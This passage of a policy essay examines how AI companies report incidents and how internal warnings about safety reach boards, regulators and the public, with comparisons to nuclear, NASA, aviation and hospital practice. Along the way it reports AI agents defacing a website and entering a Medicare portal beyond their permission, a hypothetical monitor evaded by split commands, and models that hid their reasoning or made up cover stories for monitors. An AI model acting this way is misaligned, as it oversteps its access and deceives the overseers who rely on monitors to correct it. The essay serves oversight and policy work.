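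OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. It described the incident as misalignment (the agents hadn't followed human intentions) of a kind it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. It promised to publish a framework for reporting them. The four laws support its point about standards, because it is far from obvious that defacing a dormant website is a "serious" or "critical" incident. But OpenAI's statement didn't say when the company learned about the wiki, which it could have disclosed without an industry standard.

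On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. Under Article 55, the Act's confidentiality rules cover information that officials obtain from companies. These rules protect trade secrets, but they also make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company met its deadline. An attacker or competitor seems unlikely to gain anything from knowing the date.

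Representative Pat Ryan said that he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. That contrast would be good evidence that companies disclose more under a legal duty than in response to legislators' letters if OpenAI reported to the Commission before the press coverage, but much weaker evidence if it reported afterwards.

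### The Australian Medicare portal

A second notice went to the Australian government. In June, one of OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

If those dates are right, OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access. That would miss a 72-hour deadline, and would meet a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August. The time investigators need to establish what an agent did and whose system it was may justify the delay. But a company can say "we think our agent entered your portal in June, and we are still checking" on the first day, and the three American laws allow developers to amend their reports later.

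None of the four laws would clearly have helped Australia. Under these laws, ordinary incident reports go to European or American officials, and companies have no general duty to tell a system's owner that an agent entered it. The owner usually has the most urgent need to know, because it can look for stolen data and fix the security flaw. An early report to California about the Medicare portal might have helped officials there understand the trend, but they would have had to decide whether to tell anyone in Canberra.

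### Would earlier reports help?

Officials who learn of a weakness early can ask questions that the company's own staff have stopped asking. They can also notice when several companies have the same problem, which no company could see alone. The arguments against earlier reporting are that officials might get too many reports, secrets might leak, and companies would write the reports to protect themselves.

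The number of reports depends mostly on the threshold for reporting. Suppose five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, about as many as OpenAI has reportedly admitted in its tests, and an official spent two days on each. That would take 800 working days a year, or about four people. If each developer instead reported 100 suspicious test results a week, officials would receive 26,000 a year, and reviewing them at two hours each would take about 30 people. A state could easily staff the first system, but most reports would probably go unread under the second.

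Leaks are a more serious worry, because a report about how to get past a monitor is also a set of instructions for doing it. Kolt and colleagues think the officials who receive such reports must be able to protect them, understand them and act on them independently. They suggest sending reports to different agencies by subject, so a cybersecurity agency might handle those about hacking. California instead sends its reports to an emergency office, but limits access to staff who need to know. New York's law may contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use assessments under section 1421 from public disclosure, but the duty to submit summaries of them is in section 1422, so somebody could argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

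Companies could make reporting a weakness less dangerous by telling the regulator that it exists, how serious it is and what they are doing about it, while keeping the method of attack on their own premises for officials to inspect. The regulator can ask why a company is still running its agents without keeping a working example of the attack, such as a split command, in its files.

A company that fears a fine for leaving something out may report everything, burying the important fault among hundreds of trivial ones, while one that fears lawsuits may send only two vague paragraphs approved by its lawyers. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions, and other developers will have noticed. Lawmakers could stop the state from using an early report as proof of fault while leaving it free to prove the same facts in other ways.

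Existing duties therefore seem too narrow, but a duty to report every known limitation would be too wide. A sensible middle course would require companies to report any safeguard that performs materially worse than they have claimed, and any agent that gets past a barrier meant to contain it. The company would have a few days to file a short first report, which it could correct later. The invented company would have to report that its monitor misses half of all split commands, but not every odd result its tester investigates.

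## What gets a blocked warning through?

A company can report to a regulator only what somebody inside it has passed on. At the invented company, the team leader closed the tester's entry about the monitor, and none of the four AI laws would have made him reopen it. If the tester still wants the directors to know about split commands, she has to bypass him. She could file a formal objection that somebody must answer, report confidentially to an outside body, use a channel that the law protects, or talk to a journalist. Some organisations also train staff to speak up and managers to listen, so that fewer people need to bypass their managers.

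### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for employees who think it is making a mistake. They can refuse to concur with a draft or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. Under the NRC's (2023) directive on these opinions, a panel of employees who know the subject reviews the objection, and a senior manager then decides and gives the objector reasons. The manager must set completion dates for any follow-up work. An objector who is still unhappy can appeal, usually to the agency's top manager.

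Under such a rule, the team leader could not have ended the matter by closing the entry. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring would also have been entitled to a recorded answer that gave reasons.

Few people use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions filed since 2004 and 24 decisions, but did not say how many decisions changed anything. Nine of the 12 objectors who still worked at the agency answered a survey. All nine said managers had heard them, seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. The survey did not reach people who had left, some of whom may have left because of how the agency treated them.

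Another survey of staff who had filed formal objections had much worse results. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews afterwards and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% said that managers had fully considered their views before deciding. The agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews. This survey probably covered objections to drafts, so it doesn't strictly contradict the more positive one.

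Fear of reprisal spreads beyond the people who object. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes an internal study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Lochbaum obtained as a nuclear safety campaigner. The study found about five possible reports of reprisal in three years. Yet in a 2015 staff survey, 20% of employees had heard of someone who met a negative reaction within the past year, and only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. In the study's 2016 figures, 100% of the respondents who had filed professional opinions reported negative consequences, though Lochbaum points out that there may have been only one respondent. Congress later required the NRC to account for its response, and the agency did so in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*.

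### A dissent that came too late

In December 2016, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator, but the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's plant inspectors in the region, filed two opinions arguing that the extensions broke the agency's own rules and practices.

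*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) lists 18 observations by the review panel, many of which supported Pruett. Under agency guidance, staff were not supposed to even review requests for extensions of more than 14 days. The NRC had refused a similar 65-day request from another plant in 2015. The owner's risk estimate assumed that no other safety equipment would be unavailable while the generator was broken. A majority of the panel still concluded that the extensions were right. Managers had chosen three of the four panel members, and Pruett had nominated the fourth.

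Lochbaum could not understand how the panel reached that conclusion. The conclusion isn't necessarily inconsistent, because an agency can justify a safe decision badly, just as a company can write a poor safety case for a safe aircraft. But managers had chosen most of the panel, so it was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted those managers.

The delay mattered more, because the panel reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days had ended. By then, Pruett could not have stopped the reactor from running on one generator even if the panel had agreed with him completely. He could at most get better guidance for the next request, which the panel did recommend.

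The NRC has since promised to work faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency cut its target time for professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff will drop other work while they review an objection, and the agency will use a new screening tool to give more resources to objections that matter more for safety. When it tried a faster process on two objections to drafts, the reviews took an average of 7.5 business days instead of the usual 59.

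Most of the pressure for this change came from people who wanted faster licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes new reactors, argued that the agency should hear dissent without spending disproportionate resources on it. Dissenters could benefit too, since a month-long review might have finished while Palo Verde was still short of a generator. But screening is risky because someone has to judge an objection's importance before anyone has examined it properly. The tester's finding, for example, would look minor on a form that mentioned only the monitor's overall miss rate.

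It is still unclear how often dissent changes a decision at the NRC. The people Harrison interviewed for an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), broadly agreed that the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. NASA, the FAA and the US drug regulator measured their own procedures only through surveys. Harrison warned against counting objections, because the number can rise when staff trust the process more or when the agency is making worse decisions. It would be more useful to count the objections after which a decision or its reasoning substantially changed.

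### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted technical experts who did not depend on the shuttle programme. In response, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*, NASA gave certain engineers, safety specialists and medical staff independent oversight of its projects. It first organised them as a separate network and later placed this authority within its existing engineering organisations. The change brought them closer to the work but made them less separate from the people they had to challenge.

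These experts also guide objections through a process that NASA now calls formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement that someone considers important enough for higher management to review promptly. According to the agency's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, managers must document their answer in the project's records, and the dissenter can appeal level by level to the head of the agency.

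This would have given Rodney Rocha somewhere to send the email he wrote in 2003 about the missing pictures of Columbia's wing. But NASA also expects dissenters to be competent in the subject and to explain the basis for their concern. Without pictures, Rocha could not have satisfied a manager who accepted only evidence of damage, so the procedure has to treat "we need to find out" as a legitimate objection.

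NASA's later experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule shows that people can ignore dissent even when there is a procedure for raising it. Starliner's thrusters malfunctioned in 2024 while it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* says that witnesses told investigators about yelling in meetings, colleagues who berated safety engineers with their microphones muted, and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views. According to Scientific American, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership".

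NASA did make the cautious choice in the most important decision, bringing the capsule back empty and the astronauts home on another spacecraft. It is unclear from the witnesses' accounts whether formal dissent contributed to that choice.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and reported it to United. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

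The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up in 1976 to carry such warnings between companies. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts may phone for more details before removing the names. They then add the report to a public database and, if the problem is urgent, alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

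The FAA gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine her or suspend her licence, though it can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. These limits keep the immunity from encouraging careless flying.

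The system has collected more than two million reports, but that total only counts warnings sent. NASA cautions that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. The reports also can't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but some of that improvement must come from equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which the FAA required airliners to carry in response to the same crash.

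A clearer comparison comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) reported that reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year of the new system. Mistakes can't have increased 65-fold, so most such events had probably gone unreported before, although the new system may also have attracted more trivial reports. The comparison did not measure accidents.

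Through an AI reporting system on this model, other developers could learn that split commands defeat monitors, just as TWA could have learned of the danger from United's report. Protecting the person who reported it would be harder than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might make the same mistake. If only one tester has tried split commands, removing her name will not hide her from colleagues. The immunity might be more useful to her team leader, who would have ten days to admit that he had accepted a risk without the authority to do so.

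### Can training make people speak up?

Hospitals have produced some of the best experiments on this question, because junior staff often watch senior doctors make decisions. *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar et al., 2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. During a simulated operation, the surgeon told each student to do something wrong. Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) objected, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) of the discouraged students.

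That is a large effect from a few remarks by one person. But there was no group with a neutral surgeon, so the difference may be due more to discouragement than to encouragement. The students were also objecting to an obvious mistake in a simulation, and nobody measured whether they would speak up in a real hospital, where the surgeon might later write their references.

Training the people who are supposed to speak up may do less. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, gave some of 71 practising anaesthetists a workshop on challenging colleagues. In simulated emergencies, those who had attended showed no statistically significant improvement in speaking up over those who had not. A trial this small could miss a modest benefit, but the result fits the students' behaviour and what Chernov's executives said about managers creating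 the silence.

Unlike those two trials, *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily and colleagues, 2010) followed real patients, at 108 American veterans' hospitals. Seventy-four had trained their surgical teams to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and to hold checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Deaths per 1,000 operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 17 to 14 at the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 at the others.

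This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that speaking up prevents accidents, but it has two weaknesses. The trained hospitals began with a higher death rate, so they had more room to improve, and both groups ended at the same rate. The researchers also did not count how often anyone challenged a surgeon, so the briefings might have saved lives even if nobody did.

AI companies can't easily copy this method. A hospital system with 14 deaths per 1,000 operations can detect an improvement within a few years, but a company trying to prevent even one catastrophe has nothing comparable to count. It would have to measure whether warnings arrive and whether they change decisions.

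### From the "Right to Warn" to the law

In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it dropped the terms. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously.

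They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to support open discussion, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

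Companies accepted part of this. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy for raising concerns that included an anonymous hotline and stated employees' right to contact regulators. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

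Legal protection is harder to withdraw. California's SB 53 and the EU's whistleblower directive already apply to some AI workers, and US senators have proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | California SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
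| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | A substantial and specific danger to the public, a breach of federal AI law, or a security weakness |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their managers |
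| What answer they get | Monthly updates, if they use a large developer's anonymous channel | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback, normally within three months | No fixed timetable |

SB 53's anonymous channel comes close to what the tester needs. A large developer must update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share such reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. The directors who read that the monitor was "effective" would therefore also see her report.

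She would still have to qualify. Her job probably makes her a covered employee, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the monitor's weakness creates a danger large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If she doesn't have that, she might instead argue that the company has broken its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. The federal proposal would suit her better because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

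The California law, SB 53, also doesn't mention talking to outside evaluators. Two former OpenAI employees believe they lost their jobs for doing so. Other employment laws might protect employees in that position, but a tester relying on SB 53 alone would be safer contacting the attorney general before an outside evaluator such as METR.

The EU's directive comes closest to meeting the open letter's last request. It protects people who go public if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. However, the tester would need to believe that the company was breaking EU law, and a company that knows its monitor is weak is not necessarily doing so.

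The federal proposal dates from May 2025 and has sponsors from both parties. It had apparently not become law by late November 2026, when one of the sponsors, Senator Brian Schatz, responded to a news report by calling it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action on AI until the next year.

### What two dozen unnamed sources can establish

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or made up a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems,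 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The report is good evidence of a serious disagreement inside both companies. It has too many sources to dismiss easily as a few disgruntled employees, and their accounts are consistent with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

It is much weaker evidence of how many employees share the fear. If the companies had 10,000 employees between them, 25 people would be 0.25% of the staff, and some of the sources may not have been employees at all. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Readers also can't learn which model hid its reasoning, in what test, or how often. The frequency matters because a model that hid its reasoning in half of its runs would call for a different decision than one that did so in one of 10,000.

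The report also leaves open whether anyone had blocked these warnings. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared the executives would put profits first. But the models were still unreleased. The executives may have ignored the warnings and planned to release the models soon, or they may have been holding the models back because they had listened.

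An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's reply was a sensible answer to anyone who thinks the companies could solve the problem by keeping their best models to themselves. But IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that the Axios report contained no response from executives to the specific fear about profits.

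Going to the press got politicians' attention within a day. According to IBTimes UK, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Unlike a reader of Axios, a congressional committee could ask for the test results and question the people who ran the tests and the executives who received them. Leaks are most useful when they lead someone with such powers to the right documents.

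### False alarms, secrets and hotlines

An easy channel for warnings can bring in a manageable number of objections, though managers often worry about too many false alarms. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and its staff formally object about ten times. If each objection took three people 20 working days, the total would be 600 days a year, or the work of about three employees. A regulator or a large AI company can spare that much time even if most of the objections turn out to be wrong. A hotline will attract more and weaker reports, because nobody has to sign a technical argument, so it needs some screening. A company can let employees appeal if a screener rejects their reports.

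The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against going to the press than against using confidential channels. Even the Axios report described fears without explaining how to get past a safeguard. Companies can reduce the risk of harmful leaks by making their confidential channels work and by listing in advance what employees must never publish, such as model weights and working attacks. If "sensitive information" can mean anything embarrassing, employees can't tell which warnings are safe to give.

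The most serious of the three worries is that managers will treat a hotline as sufficient. In the earlier relay example, a warning had a 33% chance of surviving five handovers. Suppose the company adds a hotline that delivers 90% of the reports it receives, and half of the people with a warning use it. The chance that the warning reaches the board rises to 63%. If only one person in ten uses the hotline, the chance is 39%. Now suppose managers also become less careful because they assume that serious problems will come through the hotline, and the chance that a warning survives each handover drops from 80% to 70%. The chance that it reaches the board is then 24%, which is lower than it was without a hotline.

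A lack of hotline reports is therefore not good news by itself, as Boeing's directors found when reports to Speak Up declined. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million internal reports from American public companies. Companies whose employees used the system one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented harm, because well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. It does suggest that directors should worry more about a lack of reports than about a large number of them.

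Directors can also test the route themselves. With a tester's help, they could plant a realistic weakness in a safeguard's test results, tell nobody else, and see whether anyone reports it, how long the report takes to reach them, and whether it still mentions the split commands when it arrives. An internal auditor could repeat this a few times a year with different teams. The board would learn more about its hotline from even ten of these drills than from the number of calls.
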